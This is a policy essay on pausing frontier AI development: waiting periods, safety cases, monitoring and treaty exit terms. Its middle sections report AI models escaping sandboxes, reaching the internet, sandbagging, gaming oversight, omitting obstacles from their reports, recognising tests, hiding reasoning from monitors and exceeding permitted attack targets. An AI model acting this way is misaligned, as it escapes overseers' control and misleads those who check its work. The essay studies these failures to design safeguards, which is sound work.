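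People still direct the research. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. METR saw no major bottleneck to further progress over the next year, but was not confident about this.

The doubling is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. The index measures tasks with easily checked answers, so it could exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). There would be little reason for a special limit on AI-assisted research if the pace were only 1.1 times what it was, but the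 case is much stronger if it has doubled and is still rising.

Outsiders cannot fully check which figure is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" to go faster. The treaty's drafters face the same conflict between verification and secrecy when they restrict publication.

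Company reports alone may not be enough to establish how much AI development is accelerating. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR thought Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

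### Amodei's waiting period

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei listed "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for legislation. Full recursive self-improvement means that a model builds its successor without human involvement. His proposal would let human researchers continue but stop a company from using its newest model to improve future ones until a waiting period had passed.

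Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model helps build another, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). People would have that time to study the model. Amodei wants Congress to require the wait and a qualified agency to be able to extend it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

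Anthropic is trying a shorter version, in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to develop future ones, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Safety work is exempt, Freedom Bunker reports. Amodei said Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and that even a limited wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. The Straits Times saw the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

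The safety exemption gives safety researchers a head start. If a new model doubles the speed of their work, in 90 days they can do what would have taken 180 days with the old model, while capabilities researchers do only 90 days' worth. This avoids part of the problem with the treaty, which could hold back both safety and capabilities work.

But the exemption depends on the purpose of the work, so the obedience technique would be a problem here too. A safety team could use the new model to develop the technique during the wait, and the company could then use the technique to train a more skilful successor. The company would need a rule for safety results that also improve capabilities, such as barring capabilities teams from using them until the wait ends.

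A law would also have to define when training finishes. Developers often keep training a model for months, and a partly trained version may already be useful for research. They could also train a smaller model on the new one's answers and use that instead. To prevent both workarounds, the wait would have to cover unfinished versions and models derived from the new one.

### What the wait adds to development time

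The effect of the wait depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose its successor needs R days of work at the old speed, and the new model multiplies that speed by s. Without a wait, the work takes R/s days. With a wait of W days, shorter than R, the company works at the old speed for W days and then completes the rest at the new speed:

total time = W + (R − W)/s

The wait therefore adds:

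W + (R − W)/s − R/s = W(1 − 1/s)

Suppose a research project would take 180 days without the new model (R = 180) and the model doubles the speed of research (s = 2). If researchers can use the model immediately, the project takes 90 days. Waiting 14, 60 or 90 days for access adds 7, 30 or 45 days. Each wait adds only half its length because work continues at the original speed in the meantime. If the model made research ten times faster, a 90-day wait would add 81 days.

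The table extends the example to three successors, on the assumption that each needs the same amount of work and doubles the speed again once its wait is over.

| Wait | First successor | Second successor | Third successor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 45 days | 22.5 days | 157.5 days |
| 14 days | 97 days | 52 days | 29.5 days | 178.5 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 75 days | 45 days | 240 days |
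| 90 days | 135 days | 90 days | 45 days | 270 days |

On these assumptions, a 90-day wait gives people almost four more months before the third successor arrives, while a 14-day wait gives them three weeks. Development still accelerates in every case, because models continue doing research once their wait ends. A fixed wait therefore delays development without capping its speed. The agency would have to lengthen the wait as research got faster, which is a good reason to give it the power to do so. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, is quoted by Freedom Bunker as objecting that Amodei's plan has no comparable check on the officials who would hold such powers.

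Anthropic's recent schedule suggests that the longer waits could make a real difference. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company finished training three unreleased models, one each in July, August–September and September–October. Under a 90-day wait, Anthropic could not have used the July model for capabilities research until between late September and late October, around when the last of the three finished training. Under a 14-day wait, it could have started using the July model by mid-August at the latest.

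The calculation leaves out several factors. Some steps, such as a long pretraining run, take about the same time however fast the researchers work. A company could schedule these steps during the wait, which might then barely delay its work. It could also prepare experiments for the new model to run as soon as the wait ended. Later successors might need more work than earlier ones, which would reduce the acceleration in the table. The formula also leaves out competitors that don't observe a wait, and the value of what people learn by studying the model.

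The value of s is also hard to measure. METR's twofold figure compares Anthropic's pace in two periods, with several models in use, so it does not isolate what one new model adds. Code output is not a direct measure either. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026), who works at METR and was giving a personal opinion, points out that coding is only part of research. In all of Kwa's models, coding agents more than double a researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagree with the analysis.

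In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, that doubling would make s about 2. But according to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. An agency choosing between 60 and 90 days would need better data, probably including some of what Anthropic removed from METR's report.

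## What evidence could end a pause

A waiting period like Amodei's normally ends on a set date, whatever people have learned by then. Developers or governments could instead make a restart depend on evidence. Current proposals and company practice suggest four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it shows | Which model it concerns | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repaired model passes the test it failed | One known problem no longer appears under test | The repaired model | The model learned to pass the test, or has a danger nobody tested for |
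| Demonstrated safeguards | Monitoring or isolation held against the attacks tried | Models about as capable as those in the trial | A stronger model finds another way out |
| A safety case | Why an activity is safe enough, given all its known risks | One model in one setting | A supporting claim is false, or the case leaves out a risk |
| A research milestone | Developers have a method they lacked before | Every developer's models, if the method transfers | The method works on today's models but fails on their successors |

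### Repaired models and tested safeguards

Alaga and Schuett's scheme relies on the first kind of evidence, since the failed model has to pass stricter tests. This gives the developer a clear target, but even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If a model behaves well in n independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure would put the rate below about 0.3 per cent. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day, it could still fail almost 3,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary work.

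OpenAI's recent models show how this evidence can weaken. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base.

GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, according to system card passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It would probably have satisfied a rule that only required it to match the older model's typical scores, even though its scores were harder to trust.

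A developer can also leave the model unchanged and show that safeguards can contain it. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded its monitoring. Activation probes look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full record. OpenAI replayed the attack through this system, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (the sealed environment they were running in), more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

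OpenAI already knew how that attack had unfolded, so the replay was an easier test than an unfamiliar attack would be. Better evidence comes from an incident in September, when a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The incident supports a claim that OpenAI can detect escapes quickly, but it also shows that the sandbox failed. It can't show how many escapes the monitors have missed.

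The restart terms would also need to keep safeguards working after the pause, because a company could then save compute by cutting back on monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the inference compute it covers.

### How a safety case works

Safety cases combine separate pieces of evidence into one argument. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used them, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

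The author starts with a top claim, breaks it into supporting claims and gives evidence for each. Reviewers then look for doubts that would defeat a claim.

Suppose a developer wants to resume a paused reinforcement learning run. Its top claim is that resuming will not cause serious harm through subversion, which means the model covertly working against the developer's intentions. The supporting claims below come from a four-month assessment that Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, is carrying out at OpenAI, as thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The evidence is illustrative.

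| Supporting claim | Evidence the developer might offer |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | A review of the training tasks and of the behaviour they rewarded |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Results from outside testers who tried to provoke it |
| The model has not attempted subversion in internal use | Logs of its work for employees |
| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | Trials in which a model tries to hide a plan and testers count how often the monitors notice |

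The strongest objection to this case is that the model might be able to plan subversion without writing the plan down. That would make the last claim false and weaken the second and third, because clean tests and logs might only mean that nobody had noticed any subversion. The first claim would still hold, but it isn't enough on its own, since a model can develop tendencies that its training never deliberately rewarded.

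A simple list of passed tests would hide this dependence. But even a well-organised safety case covers only the risks its writers thought of. Pachocki writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will generalise from training to new situations, and are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. For now, many claims in a safety case have to rest on experiments with models that keep changing.

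### What OpenAI would require before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

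The documentation would cover three technical areas:

- **Alignment training.** The developer reviews its training data and repairs tasks that a model can exploit for undeserved reward. It also tracks whether the model recognises tests.
- **Containment.** The developer secures the sandboxes and the surrounding research systems, attacks them repeatedly to find gaps, and keeps records that nobody can alter.
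- **Monitoring.** The monitors must catch a high proportion of known kinds of misbehaviour. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone from another team would write a dissent report looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team would have to reply. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist would then review the documentation, and each could veto the run. Auditors would have enough access to check the claims. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the argument, OpenAI would activate a plan to pause every affected run. The company was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

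A dissent report is useful only if its author feels free to be critical. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety employees, who disputed its reasons. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, but Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* notes that some remaining staff may now hesitate to raise them.

Safety cases for training and for release have to address different questions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes developing a system, which includes training and fine-tuning, from deploying it to users or on real tasks. Before a release, reviewers can test the version customers will get, but a safety case for training has to cover versions that don't exist yet, because each training step changes the weights.

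OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of the model's alignment. Once a model has broader access, its alignment and controls on the whole system matter more. Good evidence that a sandbox holds could therefore justify more training but not a release, since customers will use the model outside that sandbox.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They don't cover pretraining or deployment, whether internal or external. A pause agreement that adopted them would need to require a separate safety case before a company could use the resulting model for its own research.

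thezvi called the list a good start but doubted that all of it together would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wanted developers to treat any attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. For a restart decision, this would be a useful addition, because a blocked attempt is good evidence about the sandbox and bad evidence about the model.

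### Models that recognise tests

A test is useful evidence only if the model behaves in it roughly as it would elsewhere. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 0.83 at telling the two kinds apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human comparison group scored 0.92.

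Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But they found causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they think someone is evaluating them, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

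Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that tests of GPT-6 Astra had found two related behaviours by September 2026. In "sandbagging", the model deliberately performs worse than it can. In "oversight gaming", it reasons about how people are assessing or monitoring it and acts in a way that can undermine the assessment. thezvi adds that GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised tests without mentioning this in its written reasoning, so a count based on that reasoning would underestimate how often it recognised them.

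Whether a model can recognise a test can greatly affect how useful "passed the evaluation" is as a restart condition. Suppose a repaired model has a 50 per cent chance of still being dangerous, and a safe model always passes the test. If a dangerous model that doesn't recognise the test passes 10 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 9 per cent.

Now suppose that a dangerous model recognises the test 80 per cent of the time and always behaves well when it does. Its chance of passing rises to:

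0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82

After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is then:

(0.5 × 0.82) / (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.45

The regulator has learned almost nothing, since the chance was 50 per cent before the test. These probabilities are invented, but the problem is real. Repeating the test helps little if the model recognises it every time. A failure would still be strong evidence of danger, so the test is more useful for starting a pause than for ending one.

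Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more like real work. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many serious misalignment flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but a model that is better at avoiding detection would also trigger fewer flags.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Developers have tried to learn more than a model's behaviour shows by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. In July 2025, researchers from several leading companies recommended more work on this kind of monitoring (Mądry, Michael and colleagues, 2025). They called it promising but imperfect, since some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed.

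Pachocki explains that OpenAI relied on monitoring the model's reasoning because training rewards only the result, so the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning. OpenAI's guidelines keep automated graders from seeing the reasoning to avoid creating that incentive.

In March 2026, a study by researchers at OpenAI and three universities seemed to support this approach. They gave more than 13 models over 14,000 tasks with instructions about the reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. A model that can't follow such an instruction will probably struggle to disguise its reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most models succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time, with a range of 0.1 to 36.1 per cent. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3 per cent of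 the time in long reasoning.

That reassurance lasted about six months. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included results from a similar test. On reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Financial Express gives these rates:

| Model | Followed instructions to change its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The March figure for GPT-5.4 Thinking is not directly comparable because it comes from reasoning of a different length. Avoiding a word is also much easier than concealing a plan over hours of work. But OpenAI also found more direct signs of trouble. GPT-6 Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when told someone was monitoring it, and a few successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning at all.

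In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) measured monitorability indirectly, by how well a model solves problems without written reasoning and how well it can control that reasoning. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on data generated by other models could increase the second. They concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, though they call both measures imperfect.

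The March study had found that one type of reinforcement learning greatly reduced a model's control over its reasoning. Both results may be correct for the models and methods tested, but they make it risky to assume that a finding about one generation of models will hold for the next.

A model's written reasoning is still useful evidence. In simulated cyberattacks run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra often acknowledged in its reasoning which targets it had permission to attack, then went beyond them anyway, which a monitor could have caught. In thezvi's view, monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape, at least for now. In a safety case, incriminating reasoning therefore counts strongly against a model, but its absence is increasingly weak evidence in the model's favour.

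### Pachocki's monitoring milestone

Because of this decline, Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that developers reach a monitoring milestone before they cross a common limit. His example in the OpenAI post was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also proposed that the criteria for passing the first threshold focus on monitorability.

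This condition, unlike a passed test, concerns a method that every developer needs, so one company could not lift the limit for anyone by repairing its own model. But the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters.

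"A successor" is too vague a condition for ending a pause. The condition has to specify how well the new monitor must work. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sees promise in combining written reasoning with activation monitoring, but OpenAI was already using activation classifiers in August. If developing such a tool were enough, the company could claim to have met the condition before he proposed it.

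OpenAI's earlier research offers a starting point. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, proposed three types of test:

- **Intervention.** Testers change something that affects the model's behaviour, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can detect its influence.
- **Process.** The monitor has to identify how the model reached its answer.
- **Outcome-property.** The monitor has to identify a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated.

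In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets, along with code for their score, g-mean². The score multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of bad cases and clears 95 per cent of harmless ones scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no harmless cases.

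A workable milestone might require a monitor to reach a minimum score on secret tests, including tests with models trained to hide misbehaviour. The minimum should depend on how often the model acts, because a monitor that caught 99 per cent of harmful attempts would still miss 100 out of 10,000.

Each developer should have to meet the standard with its own models, because a monitor built for one company's design may work badly on another's. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI recently changed its architecture so that a model can do more thinking before each token of written reasoning, which may make the reasoning less transparent.

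The hardest part is that developers can test a monitor only on models below the limit, but meeting the milestone would permit models beyond it. The evidence so far suggests that monitoring gets harder as models improve, so a monitor that barely passes would probably fall below the standard soon after development resumes. The standard therefore needs to require a monitor to pass by a margin, and the first step past the limit should be small enough for developers to test the monitor again before going further.

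### Optimising for the condition

Once money depends on a piece of evidence, developers will try to produce it, and they may do so without making the model safer. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. If a developer tests ten slightly different versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 65 per cent. The developer can therefore get a dangerous model through the test without cheating, by revising it until it passes.

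The problem is worse with monitors. If a developer trains a model until its monitor stops raising alarms, the model may have stopped misbehaving, or it may have learned to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded several models' written reasoning during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough such grading would cause harm.

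Alaga and Schuett suggest private test questions, which would help here. An outside body could also hold back a monitor that the developer never uses in training. That body should see every failed attempt, because one pass after twenty failures is much weaker evidence than a pass on the first try. A safety case should describe each failure and what the developer changed after it.

Developers could also put too much effort into whatever the condition measures. If the milestone covers only monitoring, they have less reason to work on alignment or security, even though a monitor is little use if the company can't stop what it detects. Requiring several kinds of evidence makes the condition harder to satisfy by accident, but also gives the parties more to argue about.

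### When the evidence requires the paused model

A developer may be unable to show that a model is safe without building it. Help Net Security reports that in August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. This is a sensible place to start, but smaller runs may miss abilities that appear only in larger ones. If monitoring gets harder with scale, a monitor will also perform better in the smaller runs than it would on the full model.

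Pachocki argues that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has usually been closely tied to general AI progress. For example, chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only because developers had built reasoning models. This link makes a long pause harder to justify, though the argument is also convenient for a company that wants to keep building. OpenAI and others still have plenty to learn from their existing models, including why GPT-6 Astra sometimes writes no reasoning during an attack.

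Researchers could partly estimate how well monitors would work on a stronger model without training one. They could use deliberately weak monitors on the strongest existing model and measure how quickly detection falls as the gap in ability between monitor and model grows. If it falls steadily, they can make a cautious forecast for the next generation, but a sudden jump would make the forecast wrong.

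A restart in stages would provide more direct evidence. A developer could do a fixed amount of training, stop, test the new version in isolation, and update its safety case before the next stage. The parties would have to accept that each stage creates a model slightly more capable than any they had tested. They could reduce the danger by running the first stages at a single secure site, such as one of the scientific preserves in the hardwired pause proposal.

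Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, is more pessimistic. He argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and that researchers are unlikely to find a way soon. If he is right, a pause that requires such evidence before it ends could last many years, and the parties would come under growing pressure to accept weaker evidence.

### Mathematical proof of safety

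*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) sets a much stricter standard. It argues that the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence is to build systems that provably meet requirements set by people.

First, people write a requirement in a formal language. An AI system then produces a program and a mathematical proof that the program meets the requirement, and a small, simple checker verifies every step of the proof. People do not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because the checker will reject an invalid proof however capable the AI is.

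Today's large models are networks of numbers that people can't read the way they read ordinary programs. Tegmark and Omohundro hope AI-assisted interpretability tools will extract what a network has learned and turn it into code that people can verify. They also want hardware that runs only code with a valid proof.

Requiring proof before ending a pause has one major advantage, which is that a proof covers every case within its assumptions, whether or not the model recognises a test. The requirement also faces three serious objections.

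One problem with relying on formal proof is that nobody can write "does no serious harm" as a formal requirement. Proving narrower requirements would still help. For example, a DNA synthesis machine could provably refuse every sequence on a list of dangerous ones. But someone has to write the list, and a general-purpose model can cause harm in far more ways than a DNA machine can.

Another objection is that a proof applies to a mathematical description of a system, which may not match the real one. A proof that a sandbox has no route to the internet would have been worthless in September if it had assumed that OpenAI's network was correctly configured. Supporters could include the configuration in the proof and make cautious assumptions about the hardware. The description would then match the real system more closely, but engineers would still have to check those assumptions by inspection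 and testing.

The last objection is that frontier models have too many parameters for the task to be feasible. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that AI will do most of the work. AI has improved quickly at formal mathematics. In November 2026, thezvi mentioned a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, produced with Claude in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. But nobody has a precise statement of what safety means for a general-purpose model, as mathematicians do for the Riemann hypothesis. Turning a frontier network into readable code is a separate unsolved problem, and it may require AI more capable than the pause allows.

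Requiring proof for whole frontier models today would turn a pause into a ban with no foreseeable end. Proof is more realistic for some of the parts around a model, such as the rules that cut a training cluster off from the internet or the software that checks which programs a chip may run. Such proofs would strengthen the containment claims in a safety case, but developers would still have to support claims about the model's own behaviour in other ways.

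## Who decides that a pause is over, and under what rule

The terms of a pause need to name who judges whether the evidence is good enough to restart work, set a voting rule, and settle what happens if no decision is reached. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that little attention has gone to how an agreement would end, because early proposals concentrated on the restrictions. Some people see the lack of consensus on this question as a barrier to reaching an agreement.

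Finke considers a scenario in which the NATO countries and China have signed a treaty with a compute cap like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, but some weaker states have not. No signatory can remotely shut down another's chips, so states comply mainly to protect their reputations.

### Loosening a limit or ending an agreement

A relaxation condition loosens a limit by one step, while a termination condition ends the agreement. Finke expects the cap to rise gradually, in steps. Seven threefold increases, for example, would lift a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 2 × 10²⁷, and by then ending the agreement might change little.

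Raising the cap in steps, like restarting in stages, lets the deciders check each step before they allow the next, but it doesn't make mistakes fully reversible. They can lower the cap again, but by then a developer may have trained a model at the higher level, and someone may have copied it.

Finke proposes four criteria for a good condition, in this order of importance:

- **Accuracy.** The condition should track whether the risks have really fallen, even when companies are working to satisfy its wording and other groups are working to keep the agreement in force.
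- **Preservation of sovereignty.** A state should keep a plausible way out in case its view of the risks changes.
- **Verifiability.** All parties should be able to tell whether the condition holds, using evidence they trust.
- **Precedent.** States may have more confidence in a type of condition that has worked in earlier treaties.

The order depends on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they fear it less, Finke expects the last three criteria to matter more. President Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). So for now, the US government might well put its freedom to leave ahead of accuracy.

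### How earlier treaties end

Finke looked at the exit terms of treaties on weapons and the environment. None sets a test that ends the treaty once its goal has been achieved. The terms mainly deal with a state that wants to leave early.

| Treaty | Planned length | Terms for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least 14 years or so | Two years' notice, no reason needed | Japan gave notice to end it |
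| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Notice citing "extraordinary events" | The US withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months' notice citing such events | Nobody has left, but parties accuse each other of violations |
| START (1991) | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months' notice citing such events | Later US–Russian treaties replaced it |
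| New START (2010) | 10 years, with an extension of up to five | Three months' notice citing such events | The parties extended it, Russia suspended its participation, and it has expired |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | One year's notice, after the first three years | The US left, rejoined and gave notice again |

A pause that ended on evidence of safety would therefore be unusual. The closest model in the survey is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members mainly to research. The Montreal Protocol set binding limits two years later. Finke would reverse this order for AI, because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion. Restrictions would apply from the start, and the parties would work out the conditions for relaxing them later.

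### Seven candidate conditions

Finke grades seven types of condition against the four criteria. The grades are one researcher's qualitative judgement.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium (low in the paper's discussion) |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
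| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

An agreement with no relaxation condition could still end. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can terminate a treaty at any time if they all consent. A single state generally can't withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. It might also invoke an unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances as grounds for withdrawing. Finke thinks a likely example is a state outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories.

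A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but reaching the date doesn't show that the risk has fallen. Developers who expect the pause to end on schedule could spend its last months preparing to scale up, and lobbyists would have a date to plan their campaigns around.

The grades for an absence of incidents seem generous. Existing models would stay in use during the pause, so a period without incidents would be some evidence of how well people control those models. But as Finke acknowledges, it is far from clear that it would show that development without the restrictions would be safe. Someone who wanted to prolong the pause could also cause an incident deliberately. And negotiators would have to decide which incidents were serious enough to count, since one database recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025.

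Progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, but it is also the one that most needs someone to decide whether it has been met. Finke discusses a jailbreak defence that testers attacked for a combined 3,000 hours without any of them getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. If a treaty had used that result as its condition, the parties could have relaxed the cap. But when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people got harmful answers to all ten questions within five days. A relaxation decision should therefore include a way to suspend it if new evidence overturns the old.

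### Five years, then conditions to be agreed

Finke's recommendation combines several of these. At the start of a five-year agreement, the parties would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and the parties would have to accept them. If the parties couldn't agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

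Letting the parties make the final decision is meant to prevent conditions that are too lax or too strict, since some governments will worry about AI more than others. But the default favours those who worry less, because the agreement ends if the parties agree on neither conditions nor an extension. A government that wants to resume could reject every proposal for five years, decline the extension and be free of the cap without anyone having shown that lifting it was safe.

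Making the two-year extension automatic would reduce this problem. A government that wanted to resume sooner could still use the withdrawal clause, but it would have to leave openly and give its reasons. Finke also suggests letting a chosen subset of the parties approve the next phase, so that a single small state could not hold it up.

Under the withdrawal clause, a state could leave because of extraordinary events after giving four months' notice. Finke derives the notice period from a scenario in which a state outside the treaty obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and begins to build a data centre for them. The signatories would then need time to withdraw and stay ahead. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, while the shortest planned time for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. Four months is fairly short notice for a treaty, at the 28th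 percentile of 86 agreements in a 2010 study.

This reasoning works for a cap close to the size of today's frontier runs, but not for the much lower cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and 40 per cent efficiency, about 240 chips could complete such a run in four months, and installing them takes far less time than building a large data centre. A notice period based on how quickly an outsider could reach the cap would then be too short to give the other parties much warning. A better basis would be how long an outsider would need to build something clearly more capable than the models everyone already has.

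A notice period also gives diplomats time to change a government's mind. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and reversed the decision before the notice period ended. It announced its withdrawal again in 2003, and many parties still don't recognise it. Because of disputes like this, Finke would include a withdrawal clause only if some state outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

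### Developers and auditors as judges

A developer knows its own models best and can decide fastest. But the people who review Anthropic's pretraining delay in January will also answer to public shareholders. The company went public eleven days before it announced the delay, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected in September to letting the industry police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Amodei partly agrees, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A developer's own decision may be enough to end a pause it began alone, but in a coordinated pause every other participant would have to trust that decision too.

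An outside auditor has less to gain from a restart, provided the developer doesn't control the auditor's income. But auditors are better placed to establish facts, such as how often a monitor fails, than to decide how much risk the public should bear. thezvi asks who would audit Amodei's proposed risk reports and who would decide whether they are good enough. These can be different bodies: an auditor could certify the facts and leave the decision to someone with public authority.

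According to WLRN, the Frontier Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would have a new under secretary of commerce license independent organisations to assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for a company that disobeyed.

### A regulator that can block training

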